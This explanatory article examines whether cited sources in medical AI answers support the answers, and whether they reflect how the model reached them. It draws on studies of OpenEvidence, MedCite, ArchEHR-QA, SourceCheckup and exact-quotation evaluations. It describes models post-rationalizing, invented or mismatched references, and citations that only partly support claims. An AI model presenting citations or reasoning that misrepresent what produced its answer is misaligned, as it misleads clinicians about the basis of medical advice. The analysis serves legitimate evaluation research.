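# Cited Evidence in Medical AI Answers and Whether It Makes the Model's Reasoning Interpretable to Clinicians

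## What does it mean for a medical AI answer to show its evidence?

Medical question-answering systems take a clinical question in ordinary language and return a written answer. Current systems use *large language models* (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce answers word by word. Many also display evidence beside the answer: references to journal articles and guidelines, quotations, items from the patient's chart, or a written line of reasoning. This evidence is meant to spare clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants) from having to take the answer on trust. Whether it does so depends on what it is evidence of, because a reference can confirm an answer without having played any part in producing it.

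One example is OpenEvidence, an American service that carries advertising and is free to verified health professionals. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review by a librarian and a graduate student library assistant at the University of Toronto, explains that users type a question, which can include details of a patient's case, and get a summary of the research with a linked reference list. The list can change from one month to the next. When the reviewers asked the same question about cervical screening in the service's long-report mode in April and again in May, the first report had 13 references and the second had 23. The matching article in UpToDate, an older reference work that physicians write and edit, had 74 references and listed its authors and their disclosures of interest. OpenEvidence's reports name no authors, so readers have to rely on the references for the assurance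 that a named expert would provide elsewhere.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common application was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024.

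The fullest figures on OpenEvidence's use come from a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on that study, it covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians. They asked the service about 271 million questions from January 2024 to June 2026, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. The study covers only one company's platform, three of its authors are from that company, and it did not test whether the answers were right. A more widely quoted figure, that over 40% of US physicians consult OpenEvidence every day, comes from the company, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations, labels it as such. The number of users will probably keep growing, since US hospitals can now build the service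 into their patient-record systems for free, as Hughes (2026) reported on 4 December in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the queries in the *JAMA* study were about clinical decision-making and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Clinicians also often asked about matters outside their own field. According to Nonalgorithmic, the share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. Clinicians are least able to spot a wrong answer unaided when a question is outside their field, so that is when they most need to see the evidence on the screen.

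### Where an answer comes from, and what can stand beside it

An LLM can answer a medical question without consulting any documents. It then relies on its *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it can state using only its parameters, the very large set of internal numbers adjusted during training. Because models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, developers often add a search step. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which OpenEvidence uses, the system first searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds together with the question. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate medical question-answering systems, describes RAG as a prominent remedy for unsupported or invented statements.

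Retrieval gives the model passages to use in addition to what it learned in training. Any sentence in the answer may therefore come from a retrieved passage, from training, or from both, and a reference number at the end of the sentence does not show which.

Many models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer or with it and can contain wrong steps. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, describes how this began as a technique for prompting models to break a problem into intermediate steps, and how developers have since trained models specifically to reason this way at length.

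A medical AI answer may show a clinician different kinds of evidence. A published source exists apart from the system, and anyone with access can open it. A finding from the patient's record, such as a kidney test result, also exists apart from the system, but it is a fact about one person and can be checked in the chart. According to a trade-press report, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026), the company Abridge was expanding its assistant, which draws on the chart, across more than 300 health systems in August 2026. The model writes a reasoning step itself, and there may be no document behind it. A clinician can judge whether the step is good medicine and whether it follows from the one before, but cannot look it up to see whether the model actually reasoned that way.

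A single recommendation often needs published evidence, patient data and reasoning that connects them. To advise acetazolamide for a traveller, a system might cite a guideline on altitude illness, point to a normal kidney test in the traveller's chart (the kidneys clear the drug), and add a written step explaining how they support the advice. An error in any of the three can make the advice wrong even if the other two are correct.

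### One question, four cases

In a hypothetical exchange, a physician asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that can follow a fast climb to altitude. The system answers "acetazolamide" and cites a guideline.

The guideline *supports* the answer if its text contains enough to establish that acetazolamide prevents the illness. A competent reader who has both texts can judge this. The citation is *faithful* if the guideline helped produce the answer, and written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Faithfulness therefore depends on what happened inside the system. The answer and its citation are *plausible* to the extent that they convince the reader. Plausibility varies with the reader, so a specialist in altitude medicine may doubt a page that a dermatologist finds entirely convincing.

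In the simplest case, the source supports the answer and the model used it to produce the answer. The search finds the guideline, the relevant passage recommends acetazolamide for prevention, and the model takes its answer from that passage. If the passage had recommended another drug, the model would have named that drug instead.

Now suppose that the search finds the same guideline, but the model would have answered "acetazolamide" whatever the passage contained, because the question and the drug occur together so often in its training text. The guideline still supports the answer but did not cause it. This is *post-rationalization*, in which a model answers from parametric knowledge and then attaches a source that fits. The physician sees the same screen as in the first case and cannot tell which of the two occurred, however carefully they read it. To find out, someone has to experiment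 on the system, for example by altering the passage and asking again.

A physician who only wants to know whether acetazolamide is the right drug may reasonably not care whether the system took its answer from the guideline it cites, since the guideline settles the question either way. But if next year's guideline favours a different drug, a system that draws on the guideline will change its answer, while one that answers from parametric knowledge may keep naming acetazolamide and cite the new guideline in support. After a year of checking citations and finding that they supported the answers, the physician would have good reason to think the answers were right, but no reason to think they depended on the guidelines.

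The citation can also fail to support the answer. Suppose the guideline is about acute mountain sickness but mentions acetazolamide only as a treatment for people who are already ill. "Acetazolamide" is still the correct answer to the physician's question about prevention, but the cited text does not establish it. The model may even have used the passage, taking the drug's name from it and assuming that a treatment also works as prevention. In that case the citation is faithful but not supportive. A physician who only glances at the source will miss this, because the title is right and the drug is on the page.

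Checking that the references are real will not catch it either. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standardized prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. This rules out a failure for which chatbots became notorious, but the researchers assessed only whether the references existed and what they were like, not whether they supported the clinical claims. The systematic review of early evaluations lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the platform's limitations. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary on the site iamedicale, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the system has interpreted it properly or that it applies to the patient at hand.

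In the last case, the source is wrong. Suppose the physician also asks for the dose, and the system's copy of the guideline misprints the usual adult dose of 125 mg twice a day as 1,250 mg. The model copies the figure. Support is complete because the source gives the same dose as the answer, and faithfulness is complete because the model took the dose from the source, but the answer is still dangerous. A physician who opens the source will find that it agrees with the answer, and will need outside knowledge or a second source to catch the error.

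Plausibility is a poor guide to any of this, since a clinician reading between appointments could find all four answers equally credible. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. In the post-rationalized case, an accurate explanation would be roughly "acetazolamide, because that word usually follows this question in exam-preparation material", which no physician would accept as a reason to prescribe it.

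### What Kell and colleagues asked for in 2021

Researchers were setting standards for displayed evidence before LLM products reached the clinic. In *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*, Kell, Marshall and colleagues (2021) observed that clinicians hardly used the question-answering systems of the day, and argued that they needed more than a correct answer to act on. Their example is which antibiotic to use for a urinary tract infection. A system might reasonably answer "trimethoprim 200mg", but the right treatment depends on the patient's age and kidney function and on local bacterial resistance, and the patient may not need an antibiotic. The clinician needs to see that the answer accounts for these factors before following it.

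Kell and colleagues proposed three criteria: the provenance of the evidence, meaning where it comes from and how reliable it is; "faithfulness of the evidence to the source"; and transparency about how the system chooses its answers and resolves conflicts in the evidence. From these they derived six questions about whether a system's sources are reliable, whether it offers guidance instead of a bare fact, whether the answer suits the place where the clinician works, whether it gives enough rationale, how it handles conflicting evidence, and how it handles uncertainty. Nearly all of the nine systems and datasets they assessed supplied some rationale, usually a passage of source text, but none met the standard on local context, conflicting evidence or uncertainty. They noted that the criteria themselves still needed testing in practice.

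Kell and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the answer agrees with the document, which is support, not the causal property. They ask for accurate transcription, and they prefer extracts to paraphrases so that the reader can compare the answer with the document. By this standard, the post-rationalized "acetazolamide" and the one that the model took from the guideline both pass, while the citation that concerns only treatment fails.

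In 2021 there was less reason to distinguish whether a document supports an answer from whether the answer came from it. Many of the systems under review answered by copying out a passage, so the source of the answer was plain. An LLM composes new sentences and can draw on parametric knowledge, so an answer's agreement with a document doesn't show that it came from there. The transparency criterion is closer to the causal question because it concerns how a system chooses answers, but the six questions mostly reduce it to features a reader can see on the page.

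### Two senses of "interpretable"

"Interpretable", the word people most often use for what displayed evidence is meant to achieve, is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a clinician can follow and check the argument for a medical answer, or that a clinician can learn what determined the model's answer. Only the second sense concerns the system itself rather than the argument it presents.

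Writers on medical AI easily conflate checking an answer with understanding how the model produced it. Lee, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI*, advise their fellow emergency physicians to prefer tools that give explanations or cite sources, because these let clinicians "understand how conclusions were reached and verify their validity". This is sound advice for checking answers, and they add that physicians must vet the sources themselves. But references directly help clinicians only to verify a conclusion, not to understand how the model reached it. If the model post-rationalized, citing a source it had not relied on for its answer, the reference would mislead a clinician who took it as an account of the model's reasoning.

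The review *Critique of impure reason* distinguishes the *reasoning outcome*, the event of reaching a conclusion, from *reasoning behaviour*, the flow of logic through the system that leads there. It criticises most work on medical LLMs for focusing on the outcome and disregarding the process. The review defines explainable AI in medicine as insight into reasoning behaviour, which is a demanding standard.

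Evaluations tend to measure the quality of an explanation, even when the reason for wanting one is to learn what caused the answer. Wang and colleagues argue for explainability because people trust an answer more readily when they know why the model arrived at it, which is a causal matter. But in the assessments they describe, experts check whether an explanation is present and rate it for correctness, completeness and coherence. They conclude that this kind of evaluation ensures that models understand the medicine and are not just guessing correctly. The mountain sickness example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A model could produce "acetazolamide" from a familiar pairing of words, then add a correct, complete and coherent paragraph on how the drug speeds acclimatization. That paragraph would earn full marks even though it played no part in producing the answer.

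How much the second sense matters probably depends on the question. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. A clinician checking a dose needs little more than a reliable page that contains the number, and how the model arrived at it makes little difference. A tricky case seldom has such a page. The clinician then has to weigh the model's judgment mainly by its written reasons, so it matters much more whether those reasons produced the answer.

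## How does a system find evidence and attach it to an answer?

Before the model writes anything, a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) picks a few passages from a collection that may hold millions. The references a clinician sees therefore depend on the search as much as on the model. If the search misses the right passages, the model can still write a fluent answer with a full list of sources.

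### From a question to a few passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe the standard pipeline in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* and test a typical version that they built. Developers first choose documents and split them into passages. Kim and colleagues used PubMed (the US database of biomedical articles), Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks, a collection of clinical guidelines, and StatPearls, a reference work for medical exams and continuing education. An *encoder*, a neural network trained for this task, then converts each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

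When a question arrives, the system encodes it too, and compares its vector $q$ with each passage vector $d$, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, 16 of them in this study.

Some systems have a model rewrite the question before searching, because a long case history can overload the search with side details and a very short question may give it too little to match. In the version that Kim and colleagues tried, the model drafts a reasoned answer and the system searches with that draft.

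Vector search can find a relevant passage that uses different words from the query, but it also returns near misses. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to add citations to medical answers, describes a vector search for a source on chlorotoxin that returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. An older method, BM25, matches the query's exact words and gives more weight to rare ones. The MedCite system uses both. BM25 produces a long list of candidates, then a second model *reranks* them by comparing each one more closely with the query and keeps the best 32 documents.

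Finally, the system numbers the passages and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. All the scores up to this point measure how closely a passage resembles the query. A passage can closely resemble a question without answering it, and none of these steps checks whether the passage is true.

### What the model does when it cites

*MedCite* prompts the model to answer from numbered documents and to cite "at least one document and at most three documents in each sentence", putting the document numbers in brackets after each statement. A model that follows this instruction must cite a document even for a sentence it would have written without the documents.

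An LLM generates the bracketed citation number the same way it generates the surrounding words, by choosing a likely continuation of the text. When the passages are in the prompt, the correct number is often the most likely one. But the number is not a software-generated record of which passage the model used, and the model can cite a document it was never given.

Kim and colleagues counted how often models cited documents that the search had not supplied. Of the references that OpenAI's GPT-4o listed, 10.2% matched none of the 16 retrieved passages, compared with 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The researchers then looked for these unmatched references online and could not confirm 13.3% of GPT-4o's or 77.2% of Llama's. Many of the unconfirmed references had invented titles or authors.

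Developers can catch some faults automatically. Kim and colleagues reran their models whenever the citations were not in the required format. Software can also check that a cited number belongs to one of the passages in the prompt.

### Citing during, after, or by copying

In the simplest design, the model cites retrieved passages as it writes. The passages are in the prompt from the start, so they can influence the answer. But the system searched for them based on the question, so the answer may include details that none of them cover.

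A system can instead let the model finish an uncited answer, split it into statements, and run a new search for each one. This tends to find closer matches because the query is the claim itself. But if the model had no documents while it wrote, the citations are post-rationalizations by design, because the system is finding sources for claims the model wrote without consulting them.

A system can avoid paraphrasing errors by copying its evidence directly from the source. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built such a system for hospital notes. It selects relevant sentences, uses a model to draft a template for the answer, and inserts the sentences into the template word for word. The inserted text matches the record exactly, but the model still writes the words around it. In one of their examples, the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed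 due to:" and then lists three exact quotations. Two describe the patient's ruptured aortic aneurysm and the operation. The third reports that the wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for the operation. Answers also had to stay within 75 words, so the system often condensed the quotations afterwards and lost the exact wording.

### MedCite: two searches and two scores

MedCite adds citations both while the model writes an answer and afterward. It first searches with the question, and the model writes an answer with citations. It then searches again with each statement in the answer, takes the top three documents, and asks a model which of them support the statement. Finally, it merges the citations from both passes into one list and removes duplicates. Readers of that list cannot tell which sources the model cited as it wrote and which the system added later.

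To score the result, Wang, Tan and colleagues use a judge, $\mathrm{Attr}(s,c)$, which returns 1 if source $c$ fully supports statement $s$, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 otherwise. *Citation recall* is about statements. A statement with citations $c_1,\dots,c_n$ scores 1 only if they fully support it when taken together:

$$\mathrm{Recall}(s)=1 \iff \mathrm{Attr}(s,\;c_1\cup\dots\cup c_n)=1$$

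*Citation precision* is about individual citations. Each one scores 1 if it supports at least part of its statement:

$$\mathrm{Precision}(c_i)=1 \iff \mathrm{Attr}(s,c_i)>0$$

An answer's recall is the average score of its statements, and its precision is the average score of its citations. The two are usually combined as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so $F_1$ is high only when both are high.

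A hypothetical answer about acetazolamide has three statements and five citations. The first statement, that the drug helps prevent acute mountain sickness, has two citations: a guideline that establishes it and an unrelated paper. The second gives the dose and the day to start, with one source for each. The third, that the drug prevents both brain swelling and fluid in the lungs at altitude, has one source, which covers only the brain. The citations fully support the first two statements but not the third, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Four of the five citations support at least part of their statement, so precision is 80%. $F_1$ is about 73%.

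The precision score is lenient because a source that only partly supports a statement counts in full. Wang, Tan and colleagues give an example in their instructions to human annotators. The statement is that fruits like apples are rich in vitamin C, and it cites one source on oranges, strawberries and kiwis and another on the fibre in apples. Recall is 0, but precision is 50% even though neither source connects apples with vitamin C.

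The table gives their results on 618 yes-or-no biomedical questions from a standard test set, BioASQ.

| Model | When it cites | Correct answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | While writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | Afterwards | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | Both (MedCite) | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | While writing | 85.0% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
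| Llama-3-8B | Afterwards | 72.1% | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both (MedCite) | 85.0% | 74.9% | 69.5% |

MedCite has the highest recall, and it keeps the accuracy gained by giving the model documents before it answers. Its advantage in precision is less consistent. With UltraMedical, a model specialised for medicine, MedCite's precision was 45.4%, compared with 62.2% for adding citations after the answer.

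MedCite and citing while writing have identical scores for answer quality because the second pass changes only the citations. For GPT-4o, that pass raised citation recall by 31 points. Citation scores alone would therefore show a large improvement even though the system reached its answers in the same way.

Citation scores can fall while accuracy rises. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3-8B, retrieving documents before generating the answer raised accuracy from 71.4% to 82.9%, but citation recall fell from 59.1% to 49.0% and precision from 52.9% to 42.8%. Wang, Tan and colleagues explain that the scores measure whether a source supports a statement, so a well-sourced statement can still be irrelevant to the question.

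The judge is itself a language model and is only moderately reliable. The researchers measured how well several candidate models agreed with medical doctors using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.62 on recall and 0.54 on precision, compared with 0.83 and 0.66 between human annotators. A gap of 31 points is probably real despite that much error, but a gap of two or three may not be.

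### Citing sentences in a patient's record

When the evidence is a patient's chart, there is much less to search. In the ArchEHR-QA research competition, teams answer questions from hospital notes. The organisers matched questions that patients had posted on public health forums with excerpts from de-identified hospital records (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*). Each case also includes a clinician's shorter version of the question. Systems had to write an answer and cite numbered sentences from the excerpt.

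Annotators had already marked each sentence as essential (must be cited), supplementary (may be cited) or not relevant (should not be cited). In the 100 test cases, excerpts averaged 26 sentences, of which between six and seven were essential. Precision here is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites.

In one published case, a patient asks whether medication could have cleared sludge from the bile duct without ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct through an endoscope. The essential sentences are 1, 5, 6 and 7, and a sample system answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. The answer cites two of the four essential sentences, and two of its four citations are essential, so strict recall and precision are both 50%. The competition also has a lenient score that accepts supplementary sentences, here 2 and 8, which gives a precision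 of 75% (3 of 4) and a recall of 50% (3 of 6).

These scores compare two sets of sentence numbers, regardless of which claim each number is attached to. The sample answer cites sentence 3 for the claim that drugs alone could not have flushed out the sludge. Sentence 3 describes pus in the duct and a course of antibiotics, but not whether drugs can clear sludge. The answer loses marks because annotators had labelled sentence 3 not relevant. Citing sentence 5 for the same claim would have raised the score, although sentence 5 does not establish the claim either. For 2026, the ArchEHR-QA organisers added a separate subtask for linking each sentence of an answer to the sentences that support it.

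The best strict $F_1$ in 2025 was 58.8%. The organisers' baseline, a large Llama model that cited as it wrote, had a precision of 65.3% but a recall of 32.8%. A clinician checking its citations would mostly have found relevant sentences, with no sign that about two thirds of the essential ones were missing.

Of the 24 teams that described their systems, 20 selected evidence first and then wrote the answer from it. *SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues, 2025) compared several approaches using one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Selecting sentences without writing an answer reached an $F_1$ of 59.8%, citing while writing reached 58.7%, and writing an uncited answer and then looking for its support reached only 46.9%. This reverses the MedCite ranking, though the comparison used just 20 cases. The reversal may be due to scoring, because MedCite gives credit for any source that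 supports what the answer contains, whereas ArchEHR-QA gives credit for finding the evidence needed to answer the question.

In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 draft cited answers, classify each note sentence by whether those drafts needed it, and write a final answer from the sentences classified as needed. The system placed third at finding evidence in the 2026 competition, with a strict $F_1$ of 62.9%. On the new linking subtask, where a clinician had already written the answer, its $F_1$ was 79.8%. The test sets differ, but it seems easier to find support for a given answer than to work out what evidence a question needs. The draft answers also help determine which evidence the final answer shows.

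### What a log of the steps reveals

A reference list shows only the end of this process. AskTrip, a clinical question-answering service from the search engine Trip Database, also gives each answer a transparency page that logs the earlier steps. In the company's example, a question about Aquablation (a water-jet treatment for an enlarged prostate), the page shows how the system interpreted the question and lists the searches it ran, which returned 292 results, or 202 after removing duplicates. The system scored each of the 202 documents for relevance, prioritised 26, extracted evidence from 10 and cited 8. It labelled one of the 10 extracted sources, a guideline amendment, as indirect evidence and rated its overall confidence in the answer as high.

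A reader can use such a page to see when the system misinterpreted the question, left an obvious term out of its search, or based its answer mostly on indirect evidence. The log is also stronger evidence about the system than a model's written reasoning, because it records operations the software carried out.

Some of the log's entries, though, record the results of judgments without fully explaining them. In the Aquablation example, 65 documents reached the normal relevance threshold, and the company's account does not explain how the system narrowed them to 26. The larger gap comes at the last step, when the model turns the extracted evidence into prose. The page shows which documents were available and which the answer cites, but it cannot show which extract produced a given sentence, or whether the model would have written the same sentence without any extracts.

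### Where evidence gets lost

Counts like AskTrip's also don't measure whether the system retrieved the right documents, which experts have to judge. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical professionals check each stage of their pipeline, producing 80,502 annotations. They used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval.

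The search performed poorly. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning they at least partly supported a point a correct answer had to include. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 33% of the essential points, and 26% for the exam-style questions, whose long case histories seem to have made relevant passages harder to find. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned material on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer.

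The models also cited only some of the relevant passages they received (49% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama). Of the retrieved passages they cited, fewer than half were relevant (41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama).

Retrieval made the final answers slightly worse. The share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of essential points covered also fell, by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. These changes are modest, and annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, so the evidence that retrieval failed to improve the answers is stronger than the evidence for how much worse it made them. Retrieval did help when the search found a passage supporting an essential point and the model cited it. Coverage of such points then rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama.

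In MedCite's experiments, by contrast, retrieval clearly raised accuracy, likely because of the questions used. BioASQ questions come with known supporting articles in PubMed, so the search has something to find, while a patient's question or an exam case may have no single passage that answers it.

GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. The experts judged relevance only against the essential points, so some "irrelevant" passages may have supported the sentences that cited them. Even so, the small difference suggests that GPT-4o could often answer correctly without the passage and that the quality of the citation had little effect. Llama depended more on the passages it cited, and its rate of correct statements fell from 93.8% with relevant passages to 85.5% with irrelevant ones.

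Both models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The retrieval figures don't depend on which model writes the answer, so they remain a warning for any system that searches in the same way. Kim and colleagues also improved the pipeline without replacing the answering model. They added a filter, trained on the experts' relevance labels, to remove irrelevant passages, and searched with the model's draft answer instead of the original question. With both changes, retrieval raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over no retrieval on one exam benchmark, MedMCQA, and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points on a harder one, MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained nothing on three other benchmarks, where it already scored well without retrieval.

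## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

In the pipeline Kim and colleagues tested, fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant to the question. Even a relevant passage may not support the sentence that cites it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. A list of references often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes it does not establish that either.

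Citations fail in several ways, some much easier to catch than others. The reference may not exist, which a quick search will reveal. It may be a real paper on an unrelated subject, which the title usually shows. A source on the right subject may not establish the claim, as when a guideline mentions acetazolamide only as a treatment but the question is about prevention, or at worst may contradict it. A source may also establish only part of the claim, such as the drug but not the dose, and a clinician has to compare the sentence with the source detail by detail to notice.

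### References that exist

A model without a search tool has to produce references from what it learned in training. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested this with four models on 36 clinical scenarios about neuromuscular diseases that doctors easily confuse, and looked up every PubMed number in the answers. Without an instruction to cite, none of the models gave a relevant number. When the prompt demanded a PubMed number for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different ones. Of these, 34 (5.9%) did not exist, 455 (78.9%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 88 (15.3%) belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease, though even those papers did not necessarily support the claims.

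A check for invented references would therefore have passed 94% of this list. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number in the right range usually belongs to some real paper. Ahmed and colleagues consider such a mismatched citation worse than none, because a clinician who looks up the number finds a real article and may not notice that it is about another disease.

Systems that search before answering have largely overcome the problem of fabricated references. Lotan and colleagues' audit of OpenEvidence confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in only three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. However, the audit did not test whether the references supported the answers. A clinician who clicks a link only to check that the article exists will almost always find that it does, but won't learn whether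 it supports the answer.

Ahmed and colleagues' own system cited real papers whose abstracts often did not establish its claims. The system answers from a database of linked facts, each tied to a PubMed record or a curated reference, and all 203 PubMed numbers it cited were real and in the right field. The researchers then sampled 200 claims, each paired with its cited abstract, and had GPT-4.1 label the pairs. The abstract directly established the claim in 53% of pairs. In 46% it was on the subject but did not assert the claim, and in two pairs it contradicted the claim. One of those two claims gave an antibody's prevalence as 6%, but the cited paper reported 4.2%.

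The study's summary reports this result as 99% agreement on claim support, which counts every pair that is not a contradiction. If a source must contain enough to establish the claim, the figure is 53%. The full articles may support more of the claims than their abstracts do. But GPT-4.1 graded answers that it had also written.

### SourceCheckup: from links to support

The usual baseline for support in medicine is SourceCheckup, an automated test that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They ran seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one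 unsupported statement.

An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and 1,200 questions and describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote each question from a Mayo Clinic page for patients, an UpToDate article for physicians, or a post on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Each model answered briefly and listed its sources. GPT-4 split the answer into separate statements, software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source.

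A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, including one the model listed for a different sentence. This test is looser than MedCite's citation recall, which counts only the citations attached to the statement. The score for whole responses is much stricter, because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail.

In this earlier version, GPT-4 with Bing search gave working links 99% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4 without search and 41% for Google's Gemini Pro. But the sources it listed supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its responses had every statement supported. The unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain responses. Responses averaged about six statements, so if each statement had an independent 69% chance of support, only about one response in ten would have been fully supported.

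One reason is that more than a fifth of the responses from GPT-4 with search listed no sources, although the prompt had asked for them. Of the responses that did list sources, more than two thirds must have passed. The headline figure therefore combines answers that had no sources with answers whose sources did not adequately support them, and the two problems need different remedies.

Nearly 80% of this model's responses passed on questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% passed on questions from Reddit. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, whereas the Reddit questions are more open-ended and require several sources. A clinician's question about a particular patient is probably more like the Reddit questions in that respect.

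All of these models are now old, so the figures don't measure how current products perform. SourceCheckup's more lasting result is that search nearly eliminated dead links but still left many claims unsupported by the sources cited for them.

### Exact quotations, checked one step at a time

When an answer cites a whole article, the clinician has to find the relevant passage to check a claim. A system could save that work by printing an exact quotation next to each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 models could do this.

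The study generated 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections in four American guidelines covering cardiovascular disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the options with a patient. A model selected the relevant guideline sections once, and every model under test answered from those sections, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short quotation after each claim.

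The evaluation then put each answer through a sequence of checks:

1. **Claim.** A model picked out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Citation.** Software checked that a citation followed the claim. Each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Exact quotation.** Software looked for the quoted words in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for a marked omission.
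4. **Full support.** An LLM judge read the question, the claim and the verified quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point, some points or no points of the claim, or contradicted it.

Claude-opus-5, from Anthropic, made 658 claims. It placed an exact quotation after 645 of them (98.0%), and every quotation was genuine. But the judge found that the quotations fully supported only 244 claims (37.1% of all 658), partly supported 399, and did not support two at all. None of the quotations contradicted a claim.

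In one answer, claude-opus-5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quoted guideline text gives the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12-week start. A clinician who needs to know when to start the aspirin would have to open the guideline.

Missing details like this accounted for 345 of the 399 partly supported claims. For these, Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that claude-opus-5 had been given for a passage that supplied the missing part. It found one for 316 claims. Adding these to the 244 gives 560 supported claims, or 85.1%:

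$$\frac{244+316}{658}=\frac{560}{658}=85.1\%$$

Of the remaining 98 claims, 13 had no verified quotation, 2 had quotations that supported nothing, and 29 were claims for which the search found no passage. The other 54 went beyond their sources, usually by making a recommendation stronger than the guideline did. Zhang and colleagues did not search for better quotations for these 54, because the claims themselves may well be at fault.

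The table sets claude-opus-5 beside the four best models and two weak ones. All percentages are shares of the model's claims.

| Model | Claims | With an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
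| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

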